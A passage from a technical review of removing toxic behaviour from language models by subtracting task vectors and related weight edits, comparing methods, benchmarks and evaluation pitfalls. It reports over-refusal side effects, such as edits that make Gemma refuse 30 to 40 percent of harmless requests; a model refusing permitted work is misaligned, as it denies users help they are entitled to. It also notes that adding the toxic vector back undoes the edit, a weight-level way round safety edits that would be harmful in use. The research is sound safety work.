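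A model could also avoid harmful answers by refusing too many safe questions. Hazra and colleagues checked for this with XSTest, a set of safe questions that look dangerous. Their full method, which applies trimmed subtraction and then adjusts the model's activations, reduced wrong refusals from 17.8% to 8.7% for Llama-2-7B-chat but increased them from 5.2% to 5.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The effect of subtraction alone on refusals is unknown.

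### A harder way to train the harmful copy

Plain subtraction of a harmful vector also did poorly in Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*. They introduced a method called SKU (selective knowledge negation unlearning), which changes how the harmful copy learns and then subtracts its whole vector with λ = 1. The training combines three objectives:

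- **Guided distortion** trains the copy to give the harmful answer to each harmful question. This is ordinary fine-tuning, and used alone it gives the plain task vector.
- **Random disassociation** also trains it on harmful answers that belong to other questions, so that the vector covers harmful text more broadly.
- **Preservation divergence** is meant to push the copy's answers to normal questions away from those of the original model. Subtraction should then move them back and protect normal abilities.

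(With the signs as printed in the paper, the update for preservation divergence does the opposite and keeps the copy's normal answers close to the original's. That could also protect normal abilities, by keeping them out of the vector, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the code.)

On Llama-2-7B, plain negation preserved the quality of answers to normal questions about as well as SKU did, but Liu and colleagues report that SKU's rate of harmful answers was 10 to 19 times lower than the rates for plain negation and for fine-tuning on harmless text. They found a similar pattern on harmful questions outside the training data. Gradient ascent matched SKU's low harmful rate, but its perplexity was about 50 times higher. They conclude that fine-tuning on harmful text and negating the result is not enough to remove all harmful knowledge.

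Although the questions resemble requests to a chatbot, Liu and colleagues describe their models as pre-trained OPT and Llama 2 models, not chat versions. Their result suggests that harmful answers are hard to remove with plain negation even in a model not trained to refuse, but it can't show how negation interacts with safety training.

### What instruction tuning itself changes

Comparing base and instruction-tuned models across papers is misleading because nearly everything else changes too. Zhang and colleagues removed 98% of toxic outputs from GPT-2 Large with a LoRA module but only 70% from Alpaca-LoRA. Both experiments used Civil Comments, Detoxify and the same threshold, but GPT-2 continued a single opening phrase, while Alpaca-LoRA answered 100 different instructions. Alpaca-LoRA is also a much larger model, and its edit used λ = 0.4 instead of 1. Any of these differences could explain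 the smaller reduction.

An appendix to the UniDetox paper comes closest to a controlled comparison. Lu and colleagues repeated their tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, using the same hate speech to train the toxic copies and the same ToxiGen prompts and classifier as for the base model. Before any edit, the chat model was already much less toxic than the base model. It produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 for 39% of prompts about the groups in the training text, compared with 58% for the base model. For prompts about disability, the rates were 26% for the chat model and 49% for the base model.

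Negation had hardly changed the base model, but it lowered the chat model's toxicity rate for disability from 26% to below 20%. Anti-expert decoding did about as well. Both methods kept MMLU accuracy within half a point of the original 43.4%.

This doesn't prove that instruction tuning makes negation more effective. The perplexity of the generated text rose by at least three quarters in the chat model and by only 10% in the base model, so the chat model probably received a much stronger edit. This is partly because the perplexity ceiling was based on UniDetox's results, which allowed about 16 for the chat model and just under 10 for the base model. Lu and colleagues don't list the λ they used for the chat model, so readers can't correct for the difference.

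The chat model's safety training may also have helped, since the toxic vector probably includes some loss of that training, which subtraction would reverse. This explanation is hard to reconcile with *Safety Arithmetic*, where plain subtraction failed on the same chat model. The results may differ because one test measures hateful text and the other measures harmful help, or because *Safety Arithmetic* used a much higher λ.

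UniDetox's results are clearer evidence that a method can behave differently after instruction tuning. Fine-tuning on its detoxifying text at the lower learning rate made every base model somewhat less toxic, but it made the chat model more toxic, raising the rates from 39% to 44% for the familiar groups and from 26% to 30% for disability. MMLU accuracy fell from 43.4% to 34.6%. Fine-tuning on plain GPT-2 text also raised the disability rate, to 33%. Both kinds of text are harmless, but neither resembles a chatbot's replies, so training on them probably undid some of the chat model's instruction and safety training. The higher learning rate lowered the disability rate to 13%, again with a large loss on MMLU.

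Safety prompts, by contrast, were no longer harmful in the chat model. They had raised the base model's disability rate by 4 to 6 points, but they left the chat model's rate at 26% to 27%. This partly supports Lu and colleagues' suspicion that a model needs instruction training to interpret such a prompt.

ToxiGen prompts are statements to continue, not requests, so these results show that the edited chat model writes less hateful text when it continues someone else's remark. They don't show how it responds to users' requests, which is what people mostly use a chat model for.

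All of these experiments also used older models, mainly LLaMA, Llama 2 and Mistral from 2023. In their 2026 survey, Lizzo and Heck cite only papers from 2024 as examples of using negation to suppress unwanted behaviour. Current chat models have usually had far more safety training, so these results are weak evidence of how subtraction would affect them.

A fairer test would take a recent base model and its official chat version and train two toxic copies of each, one on bare comments and one on instructions with toxic replies. Subtracting each of the four resulting vectors from each of the two original models gives eight edits. One would choose λ for each edit so that all eight reduce performance on control tasks equally, then test every edited model on both statements to continue and requests to answer. For the chat model, the control tasks should include following simple instructions, because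 the usual benchmarks may not detect the loss of that ability.

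## Lost abilities and how to limit them

Subtracting a toxic vector can make a language model worse at reasoning, exam questions and answering questions in a range of languages, probably because the toxic copy learns much more from its training text than how to be abusive. The simplest remedy is to train a second copy on harmless text of the same kind, so that most of what the two copies have in common cancels out.

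### What LLaMA-2-7B lost

In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) detoxified LLaMA-2-7B in several ways and tested each edited model on four control tasks: GSM8K (school maths problems), BBH (difficult reasoning problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and TydiQA (questions in a variety of languages). *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* reuses most of their results, including those for plain negation, and adds a method that filters the toxic vector before subtracting it.

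| Method | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | TydiQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 79.1 | 51.4 | 14.6 | 39.0 | 41.7 | 48.1 | 6.10 |
| Plain negation | 73.1 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 43.4 | 7.69 |
| Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments | 86.7 | 34.4 | 9.0 | 27.5 | 32.3 | 22.8 | 10.5 |
| DPO | 68.7 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 47.9 | 6.67 |
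| Activation subtraction | 53.5 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 15.7 | 33.7 | 21.3 | 7.76 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 14.4 | 37.7 | 41.7 | 45.6 | 6.53 |
| Filtered negation, ToxiGen vector | 32.1 | – | 14.9 | 37.8 | 39.5 | 44.4 | – |
| Filtered negation, RealToxicityPrompts vector | – | 5.9 | 14.5 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 48.1 | – |

(DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Activation subtraction removes a toxic direction from the model's last layer while it generates text. Filtered negation has two rows because it involved two separate edits, one for each toxicity test.)

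Plain negation did badly on three of the four control tasks. On MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, the model lost 3.9 of its 16.7 points above chance, or nearly a quarter. It lost about the same proportion on BBH. The GSM8K score didn't change. It was already low, but it could have fallen, as it did to 9.0 after fine-tuning on non-toxic comments.

This was a fairly strong edit, raising perplexity by 1.59, about three times the 0.5 that the standard rule for choosing λ allows. Wang and colleagues don't give their λ. A smaller one would probably have done less damage but left more toxicity, and ToxiGen toxicity had barely fallen even at this strength. Training the toxic copy for longer reduced toxicity further, but general ability had dropped substantially by the time toxicity approached the level that Model Surgery reached.

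Checking perplexity would have revealed a problem here, but perplexity is a poor guide to how much ability a model has lost. Plain negation and activation subtraction led to almost the same perplexity, yet the average score on the four control tasks fell from 35.9 for the unedited model to 31.5 after negation and 21.6 after activation subtraction. A variant of Model Surgery raised perplexity to 7.26 but lowered the average by only 1.5 points.

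For Model Surgery, Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish toxic from non-toxic comments using the model's internal activations, which gave them a direction for toxicity. They added this direction to the roughly 16,000 rows of the feed-forward weight matrices that pointed most strongly the opposite way. The edit changes only about 1% of the model's weights. It activates neurons that usually stay inactive during toxic text, which pushes the output away from toxicity. On Mistral-7B, ToxiGen toxicity fell from 83.1 to 32.5 and the average control score from 53.7 to 53.2. The edit was less effective on LLaMA-2-70B, where toxicity fell only from 84.2 to 67.7.

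Control tasks like these don't catch every kind of damage. Some of the sample outputs after Model Surgery are polite but meaningless. For example, when given a prompt full of hostile claims about trans people, the edited model wrote only that trans people are part of the thing they are part of.

Plain negation looks weakest when compared with DPO, which took the same computing time (6.9 hours on an A100), removed more toxicity on both tests and preserved almost all of the model's abilities. But DPO needs pairs of better and worse responses, which are harder to collect than toxic comments.

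### Why the toxic vector contains useful changes

Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a toxic comment, including the harmless words that make up most of it. If a comment calls someone a jackass and then complains about a veto and some consultants, the toxic copy becomes more likely to write "jackass", and also to discuss vetoes, give opinions in the first person and write short, informal sentences. Grammar probably contributes least to the change, because the base model already predicts it well and training barely changes the probabilities of well-predicted tokens.

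As a rough model, one can split the toxic vector into two parts, where s is what any online comments would teach and t is what only toxic ones would:

τ_toxic = s + t

Plain negation subtracts λs as well as λt. Suppose comment style raises a weight by 0.02 and toxicity raises it by another 0.01. With λ = 0.6, subtracting only the toxic part would change the weight by −0.006. Plain negation changes it by −0.018, so two thirds of the edit removes comment style.

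Gao and colleagues give a similar explanation for stereotypes. A vector trained on the sentence "Women don't know how to drive" contains both the stereotype and general context about people and driving. Subtracting the vector may remove the harmless context along with the stereotype.

The OPT experiments provide some evidence that models learn useful things from toxic text. All three toxic copies predicted Wikipedia text slightly better than the models they came from. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity fell from 12.516 to 12.421. But losing that benefit explains very little of the damage. By the first-order formula, subtracting 60% of the vector should have raised perplexity by only about 0.06, but plain negation raised it by a third. Most of the damage must come from moving the weights so far that the linear approximation fails. Removing the shared part s should still help, because the weights then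 move less.

In *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the overlap in individual weights. They trained a model on facts about invented authors and made a task vector for the facts they wanted it to forget. Of the 30 weights with the largest values in the negated vector, subtraction moved most in a direction that would also make the model forget the facts they wanted to keep.

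Thirty weights is a very small sample, and facts about similar authors may overlap more than toxic and ordinary text do. Still, the result shows why lowering λ is only a partial fix, since it shrinks harmful and harmless entries alike.

Subtraction may also remove knowledge about the identity groups that abusive text targets, and about dialects that toxicity classifiers wrongly rate as toxic. Gao and colleagues found signs of the first loss when they subtracted a stereotype vector from the largest GPT-2. They measured how often the model ranked a meaningful word above a meaningless one in sentences about different groups. This score fell from 92.8 to 89.2 for gender and from 93.0 to 89.8 for race, but hardly changed for religion. They used a high λ of 2, so a smaller value might have done less damage.

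### Adding a clean fine-tune

Gao and colleagues' simplest remedy uses two fine-tunes of the same model:

1. Fine-tune a toxic copy as usual and calculate its vector, τ_toxic.
2. Collect a similar number of harmless comments from the same source.
3. Fine-tune a clean copy on them, starting from the same weights, and calculate its vector, τ_clean.
4. Add the clean vector in full and subtract the toxic one, scaled by λ.

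The formula for the edited model is:

θ_new = θ + τ_clean − λτ_toxic

If the clean vector consists of the same shared part s plus a part c that only harmless comments teach, this becomes:

θ_new = θ + (1 − λ)s + c − λt

With λ = 0.6, plain negation subtracts 60% of the shared part, whereas this edit adds 40% of it and so moves the model slightly towards the style of online comments.

For OPT, Gao and colleagues used about 23,000 comments from Civil Comments with a toxicity score of zero, and the same number of toxic ones. They set λ to 0.6. The table gives the share of toxic outputs, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in brackets. The last column gives results with an added filter that removes part of the toxic vector.

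| Model | Unedited | With the clean fine-tune | With the clean fine-tune and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 24.5% (23.703) | 2.5% (23.628) | 0.5% (23.589) |
| OPT-350M | 18.5% (18.562) | 5.5% (18.312) | 3.0% (18.299) |
| OPT-1.3B | 15.5% (12.516) | 1.0% (12.675) | 0.0% (12.589) |

Adding the clean fine-tune almost eliminated the rise in perplexity. In OPT-1.3B, it left the same share of toxic outputs as plain negation, and perplexity rose by only 0.16, well within the usual limit. In the two smaller models, perplexity was slightly lower than before the edit.

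The toxicity results are less precise because they come from 200 texts per model, all starting with the same phrase. Across the three models, 18 of 600 texts were toxic with the clean fine-tune and 25 with plain negation. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the clear benefit of the clean fine-tune is in perplexity.

Gao and colleagues also don't report how toxic the clean copies are without any subtraction. Fine-tuning on polite comments had already made GPT-2 Large much less toxic, so the clean fine-tune may be responsible for much of the improvement in OPT too. This is easy to check by testing the clean copy on its own. If it does as well as the combined edit, the subtraction is unnecessary.

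The clean text has to be free of toxic comments. Wang and colleagues found that some comments labelled non-toxic in their Jigsaw training data were abusive, including one in which a Wikipedia editor called other people idiots. They blame these labels for the rise in ToxiGen toxicity after fine-tuning on the "non-toxic" comments. Keeping only comments with a toxicity score of zero, as Gao and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

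The two copies also need similar training, or the shared part won't cancel properly. In the stereotype experiment, Gao and colleagues trained one copy of the largest GPT-2 on the less stereotypical sentences for 8 steps and the other on the more stereotypical sentences for 120 steps. Adding the first copy's vector hardly helped. The score for sentences about gender was 89.4, compared with 89.2 for plain negation. For OPT-1.3B, where the remedy worked well, they trained both copies for 96 steps.

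The extra training takes little compute for small models. Training each OPT copy took less than 15 minutes of GPU time, and a second LoRA module adds only a small file. PEFT's `cat` option can combine the two modules, with weights of 1 for the clean one and −0.6 for the toxic one.

### Contrastive weight steering

Contrastive weight steering takes the difference between two opposed fine-tunes and scales it as a single vector. Applied to toxicity, the edit would be:

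θ_new = θ − λ(θ_toxic − θ_clean)

The original weights cancel inside the brackets, and so does the shared part s, whatever the value of λ. The result is θ + λc − λt. In the earlier example, where comment style added 0.02 to a weight and toxicity added 0.01, the three kinds of edit give different results:

| Edit with λ = 0.6 | Change to the weight |
|---|---|
| Plain negation | −0.6 × 0.03 = −0.018 |
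| Full clean fine-tune added | 0.02 − 0.6 × 0.03 = +0.002 |
| Contrastive weight steering | −0.6 × (0.03 − 0.02) = −0.006 |

Only the contrastive edit gives the desired change of −0.006. Real fine-tunes don't split this neatly, but the example shows why it makes sense to scale both vectors by the same amount. Equal scaling also keeps the edit small when λ is small, whereas Gao and colleagues' formula adds the whole clean vector even when λ is close to zero.

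The cancellation should work best when the two training sets differ only in toxicity. For a chat model, one could pair each instruction with both a toxic reply and a polite one, so that both sets have the same topics and question-and-answer format. Toxic and non-toxic comments drawn at random from a website are a weaker match, because the toxic ones may be about politics more often.

Fierro and Roger introduced contrastive weight steering in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025). They created two opposed training sets by instructing a model to show a trait or its opposite while answering simple questions, then removed the instructions before fine-tuning. They used the resulting vectors to change traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On sycophancy tests that differed from the training questions, the vectors worked better than editing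 the model's activations, especially at changing the content of answers and not only their tone. Fierro and Roger checked for side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, tested the method on refusals and found a serious side effect. They trained one copy of Gemma-3-4B, a Google chat model, to refuse harmful requests and another to comply with them, then added the difference to the original model. Raising the strength from 1.0 to 1.5 suddenly made the model refuse many harmless requests as well:

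| Type of harmful request in training | Harmless requests refused at strength 1.0 | At strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | 4.2% | 40.2% |
| Legal advice | 3.2% | 34.4% |
| Sexual content | 3.6% | 32.2% |

Cancelling the shared part therefore doesn't make a large edit safe, and a search over widely spaced values of λ could jump from an edit that seems harmless to one that ruins the model.

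The jump disappeared when Kasliwal and colleagues trained only the output matrices of the feed-forward layers. They also tried training only the parts of these matrices that most affected refusals. For requests about crime, this cut the share of harmless requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused from 15.4% to 2.6%, while refusals of harmful ones stayed about the same (86.0% and 83.6%). For sexual content, however, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 3.8% to 7.2%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

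The more restricted version can also cause losses that a standard benchmark misses. After the edit for sexual content, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by only 0.8 points on MMLU and 0.6 on GSM8K, but it fell from 73.9 to 65.4 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

None of these experiments measured toxicity. Contrastive steering is a promising way to remove comment style from a toxic vector, but the OPT results with a separate clean fine-tune are still the most direct evidence.

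### Filtering the toxic vector

Gao and colleagues' full method, Ethos, also filters the toxic vector. It uses SVD to split the clean copy's weight matrices into separate directions, measures how much toxic training changed each one, and ignores the small changes on the assumption that they represent general knowledge. With the clean fine-tune, filtering reduced the number of toxic texts across the three OPT models from 18 to 7 out of 600, a difference of about two standard errors. Without the clean fine-tune, filtering didn't help, and OPT-1.3B's perplexity was 16.603, almost the same as after plain negation. The clean fine-tune was therefore responsible for nearly all of the improvement in perplexity.

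*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* filters the toxic vector before subtracting it. The filter removes directions that the toxic vector shares with the task vectors of other LLaMA-2-7B fine-tunes, trained on subjects such as physics, clinical notes and the Roman Empire. Control scores fell more slowly when the pool of other models was larger, which supports the idea that the shared directions contain useful abilities. But the large advantage over plain negation in the LLaMA-2-7B table isn't a fair measure of filtering, because the filtered vectors came from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, the same corpora as the tests, while the copied figures for plain negation apparently came from a vector trained on Jigsaw comments. A fair test would subtract the same ToxiGen vector with and without the filter.

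Two newer methods use examples of text that the model should still handle well. Cai and colleagues' method, PerTA, multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight between 0 and 1:

w = |g_forget| / (|g_forget| + |g_keep|)

Here g_forget and g_keep are the gradients for that entry on the unwanted and wanted text. The edit keeps 80% of the change if they are 4 and 1, and 20% if they are 1 and 4. SAGE, by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, instead records the model's activations on a small sample of wanted text and shrinks the parts of the edit that would change those activations most. Across several unlearning methods, it improved the model's memory of the invented authors it was meant to keep by 26% on average. Both methods were designed to make models forget facts, so their value for detoxification is unknown.

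### Which control tests to run

Each test should compare the edited model with the original under the same settings. A useful set would be:

- **Perplexity on Wikipedia and on harmless comments.** A rise only on comments suggests that the edit removed comment style, so a clean fine-tune should help. A rise on both suggests that λ is too large.
- **Reasoning and knowledge, for example BBH and MMLU.** If these scores fall while perplexity stays within its limit, the limit is too loose for this model.
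- **Questions in several languages.** If the toxic text was all in English, a fall in other languages means that the damage extends well beyond the style and topics of that text.
- **Following instructions, for chat models.** A fall on IFEval suggests that the edit removed some instruction training. The toxic copy may have started from the wrong model, or its replies may not have fitted the instructions.
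- **Harmless questions about identity groups, and harmless text in different dialects.** Vague answers, new refusals or higher perplexity suggest that the edit suppressed the subject or the dialect along with the abuse. The clean text should then include more of both.
- **A random vector of the same length in each layer.** If it causes similar losses, the size of the edit is probably to blame, and a smaller λ is more likely to help than a cleaner vector.

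## Checking that the edited model is less toxic

A toxicity score can fall without the model behaving any better. The classifier may miss the toxicity that remains, or the model may now write nonsense, which often scores as harmless. Even a real improvement may disappear when someone fine-tunes the model again.

### Whether Detoxify shares data with the toxic vector

The overlap depends on the version of Detoxify. Unitary says it trained the `original` model on Wikipedia comments, `unbiased` on Civil Comments and `multilingual` on both. According to release notes copied on Ecosyste.ms, since September 2021 the `unbiased` weights have come from a model trained on both collections.

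With `unbiased` or `multilingual`, the overlap is probably almost complete. TensorFlow's catalogue page for the Civil Comments data, *jigsaw_unintended_bias*, lists 1,804,874 training comments, about nine tenths of the collection. A toxic copy fine-tuned on the comments rated most toxic would therefore learn from much the same text, with the same ratings, as the classifier did.

Ilharco et al. and Zhang et al. both made their toxic vectors from Civil Comments and scored the results with Detoxify, but neither specifies which version. The classifier may therefore have been trained on some of the same comments used to make the vector. In either case, the toxicity labels followed the same rating scheme, because Unitary gives a single scheme for all of Detoxify's training data.

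The vector and the classifier can miss the same kinds of toxic text, even though the classifier scores newly generated text rather than training data. Suppose a model writes 100 toxic texts in a thousand, of which 60 are open abuse and 40 are politely worded stereotypes, and the classifier detects only the open abuse. If subtracting the vector removes 50 of the 60 and 4 of the 40, the measured rate falls by 83% but the real one by only 54%.

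Nobody has measured this gap for the GPT-2 results. But the overlap can't explain every success. Lu and colleagues trained their toxic copies on hate speech from a different dataset, and negation still made OPT-6.7B less toxic according to both Detoxify and Perspective API. These two scorers are related, however. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, because all of its training data comes from Jigsaw's competitions. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated classifiers.

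For a vector made from Civil Comments, a better second scorer is `roberta-hate-speech-dynabench-r4`, which detects abuse aimed at social groups. Hawkins and colleagues used it. It would be a poor choice for Lu and colleagues' vectors, because it comes from the same project as their hate speech data. By design, it leaves much ordinary rudeness unflagged, so people should read the texts that it and Detoxify score differently. Atil and colleagues instead chose a classifier trained on TRuST, a human-annotated dataset, because it generalized better than other toxicity classifiers.

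### False alarms and missed hate

Toxicity classifiers react strongly to particular words. In early tests by Jigsaw, Perspective API gave a high toxicity score to the sentence "I am a gay man". Hartmann and colleagues review later studies that found similar false positives for reclaimed slurs, African-American English and counterspeech (text that argues against hate). Perspective API also often missed implicit hate, because recognizing it requires background knowledge.

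If subtraction makes a model stop mentioning gay people, its toxicity score may fall because there are fewer false alarms, even though the model is no less abusive. A simple check is to count how often the outputs mention each identity group before and after the edit and, if mentions drop sharply, to compare toxicity only among the outputs that still contain them.

False alarms can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose a classifier detects 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. If an edit lowers the true rate of toxic outputs from 5% to 0.5%, the measured rate falls from about 4.5% to 0.9%, so a 90% reduction looks like a reduction of about 80%.

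The probability that a text is toxic also depends on how common toxic texts are in the set being scored. Gehman and colleagues interpret Perspective API's scores as probabilities, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalizes them on a dataset in which half of the texts are toxic. If the scores are accurate for that dataset, a text in it that scores 0.8 has an 80% chance of being toxic. Among outputs of which only 1% are toxic, the same score would mean a chance of about 4%. After a successful edit, a large share of the flagged outputs may therefore be false alarms.

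Perspective API also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation doesn't mention. An insult in the third paragraph of a chatbot's long reply would not affect the score.

### Scores that change over time

Jigsaw retrains Perspective API, often without announcing it, so the same text can get different scores in different years. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, over two years after its release. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676.

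Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the published outputs of UDDIA, a detoxification method that was a few months old. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the text was the same. Anyone who compared a new model's score with the published figure could have reported a 29% improvement for an edit that did nothing. Scores changed by different amounts for different models, which affected rankings. When they rescored a public benchmark of 37 models, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place for its share of toxic outputs.

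The outputs of the original and edited models need scores from the same version of the classifier, preferably from the same day. If the analysis separates toxic prompts from non-toxic ones, the prompts need new scores from that version too.

Perspective API is no longer a sensible basis for a new test. In early December 2026 it is still running, but Jigsaw accepted new access requests only until February and will shut it down at the end of the month. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but the archive can't provide scores for new outputs. They recommend using it only for historical comparison. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside human labels.

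Open classifiers change as well, but users can keep the old weights. The developers of Detoxify replaced the `unbiased` weights in 2021, and Unitary warns that the copies on Hugging Face give different results from the Detoxify library. The version name is therefore not enough to reproduce a score, so it's best to save the weights file with the results.

### Thresholds and repeated tries

The two most common toxicity metrics measure different things. Zhang and colleagues report the share of single outputs that score above 0.8, which is roughly how often a user sees strongly toxic text. Lu and colleagues report the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 outputs scores above 0.5, which is closer to what a user experiences when they keep pressing "regenerate".

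If each output is toxic with independent probability p, the chance of at least one toxic output in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1% and k = 25, this is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. Other rates convert as follows:

| Toxic share of single outputs | Chance of at least one in 25 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.5% | 12% |
| 1% | 22% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 5% | 72% |
| 10% | 93% |

The same relative improvement can look large or small on the 25-try measure, depending on the starting rate. Halving the single-output rate from 1% to 0.5% nearly halves the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 tries, but halving it from 10% to 5% lowers that chance only from 93% to 72%.

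Some prompts are much more likely than others to provoke toxic text. Suppose that 5% of prompts lead to toxic text one time in five and the rest never do. The single-output rate is again 1%, but only about 5% of prompts produce a toxic output in 25 tries, rather than the 22% expected if all prompts were equally risky. Calculating one measure from the other therefore requires results for each prompt.

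The threshold matters too. If an edit softens insults so that their scores fall from 0.85 to 0.7, the share of outputs above 0.8 drops to zero and the share above 0.5 doesn't change. Reporting both thresholds makes this visible. (Even the standard 0.5 is slightly ambiguous. Pozzobon and colleagues noticed that the RealToxicityPrompts paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic, while its code doesn't.)

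The method of picking tokens and the length of the output also affect the result. Lu and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of likely tokens that together have 90% of the probability, and stopped after 20 tokens. Hawkins and colleagues always took the most likely token and stopped after 50. Always taking the most likely token should give the same output every time, so repeating a prompt reveals nothing new. A model whose sampled outputs are toxic 5% of the time could score zero on such a test if its most likely output is always polite. But longer outputs leave more room for an insult.

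### Broken and evasive text

Gradient ascent reduced the GPT-2 models' toxicity rates to 0.0% by destroying their ability to write. The average toxicity scores make even less sense, because Ilharco and colleagues report 0.45 for GPT-2 Large but 0.00 for GPT-2 Medium and Small, although all three models were equally useless. With a threshold of 0.4, GPT-2 Large would have looked like one of the most toxic models in the experiment if its scores clustered around their average.

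More recent editing methods can fail in a similar way. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) edited six models, from Llama2-7B to Qwen3-8B, to make them refuse harmful requests. They used DINM, which locates and changes the weights most involved in unsafe answers, and a form of targeted fine-tuning, but did not test negation.

One strong setting of DINM almost eliminated unsafe answers on a test of 50 requests, but many of the answers were just repetitive text. In one example, an edited model answered a question about hacking a cash machine by repeating the word "Car". Safety classifiers usually rate such answers as safe. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification. Stronger edits generally led to fewer unsafe answers and more repetition, so choosing the model with the lowest toxicity could mean choosing a broken one.

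They built a simple detector for the worst cases. It flags an output if a single token dominates it, if repeated sequences cover most of it, or if it ends in a loop. The detector doesn't evaluate meaning and can run on every output, but it can't detect fluent text unrelated to the prompt.

A relevance test can check whether the edited model's outputs still depend on its prompts. A reader sees an output with two prompts, the real one and another chosen at random, and picks the one the output belongs to. If the outputs don't depend on the prompts, readers will be right only about half the time. The original model's outputs should be tested the same way, because base models also produce off-topic text.

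Evasion is harder to judge because a refusal may be the best reply to a demand for insults but is a mistake when the question is harmless. Raters should therefore label refusals separately from answers.

Counting outputs that are non-toxic, coherent and relevant is also more informative than counting toxic ones alone. Suppose the original model produces 950 non-toxic outputs out of 1,000, and 930 of those are coherent and relevant. The edited model produces 990 non-toxic outputs, but 300 of those are incoherent or irrelevant. The toxicity rate has fallen by 80%, from 5% to 1%, but the number of good outputs has fallen from 930 to 690.

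### What human readers should look at

Automatic scores make many mistakes on generated text. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves, they agreed with Perspective API on 80% of them, compared with 88% for 100 web documents. Negation usually changes the toxicity rate by only a few percentage points, much less than the 20% error rate. Many of the errors will affect the original and edited models equally, but an edit that changes the style of the text can change the errors too.

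Reading a purely random sample is inefficient. If 1% of outputs are toxic, a sample of 200 will contain only about two toxic ones. It's better to read a large share of the flagged outputs and a separate random sample of the rest, then combine the results.

Suppose a classifier flags 250 of 25,000 outputs, which is 1%. Readers check 200 of these and find that 120, or 60%, really are toxic. They also read 300 unflagged outputs and find 3 toxic ones, or 1%. The estimated true rate is:

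0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 1.6%

Most of the toxicity in this example is in texts the classifier did not flag. The estimate is rough, because 3 in 300 is compatible with a rate from 0.2% to 2.9%. If the readers find many missed cases, they should read more unflagged outputs before comparing the two models.

The readers shouldn't know which model wrote each text, and the people who made the edit shouldn't be among them. Disagreements are also worth recording, because an average would hide them. If two readers call a text harmless and one calls it hateful, someone may have made a mistake, or the text may hurt some people and not others.

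### Whether the edit lasts

The best direct evidence that negation generalizes is still that some of Lu and colleagues' models produced less hostility towards disabled people, a group missing from the training text. But this was all English hate speech, so it doesn't show whether the same vector would reduce, say, threats or sexual harassment.

Evidence on other languages comes from other editing methods. Dong and colleagues translated their requests into eight languages, including Hindi, Thai and Chinese. DINM and targeted fine-tuning worked only with certain combinations of model and method, whether the model was edited and tested in the same language or in different ones. The edits were also less effective when they targeted several unsafe behaviours at once. Negation changes the weights differently and may transfer better or worse. Lizzo and Heck list unlearning across languages as an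 open problem.

Testing the model in other languages requires a scorer that works in them. Detoxify's `multilingual` model covers only English, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Turkish and Russian. Perspective API supports more languages, but Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A scorer with this flaw could rate a model's toxic Hindi output as non-toxic both before and after the edit.

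Later fine-tuning is probably a greater risk, but the main negation experiments measured toxicity only right after the edit. The closest evidence is from models that their developers had made less toxic through instruction tuning. When Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned such models on harmless instructions, the share of toxic outputs from Google's Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.6% to 6.0%, nearly as high as the base model's 6.6%. But two popular variants of Llama-3.1-8B that other developers had fine-tuned for Chinese and German showed no clear change. It's unknown how often harmless fine-tuning would undo negation.

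Fine-tuning on toxic text should reverse negation quite easily, because it moves the weights in roughly the direction the edit subtracted, τ. With λ = 0.5, the edited model is only half as far from the base model as the toxic copy is. Research on other methods also gives little reason to expect the edit to last. Atil and colleagues cite studies in which models recovered dangerous knowledge they had supposedly unlearned after a little targeted training. They also describe a DPO study in which the parts of the model that promote toxic text survived mostly intact, and small changes elsewhere kept them from becoming active.

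A direct test would fine-tune the original and edited models on the same few hundred toxic comments and measure the toxicity of both at regular intervals. If the edited model becomes as toxic as the original almost immediately, negation has only suppressed the behaviour. If it stays less toxic after the same training, the edit provides some lasting resistance to toxic fine-tuning.

No training is necessary for someone who has both the edited weights and the toxic vector. Adding λτ restores the original model, apart from rounding:

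(θ − λτ) + λτ = θ

Adding (1 + λ)τ to the edited weights produces the toxic fine-tuned model. Negation can therefore improve how a model behaves for ordinary users, but it doesn't protect against people who can change the weights.

### A test protocol

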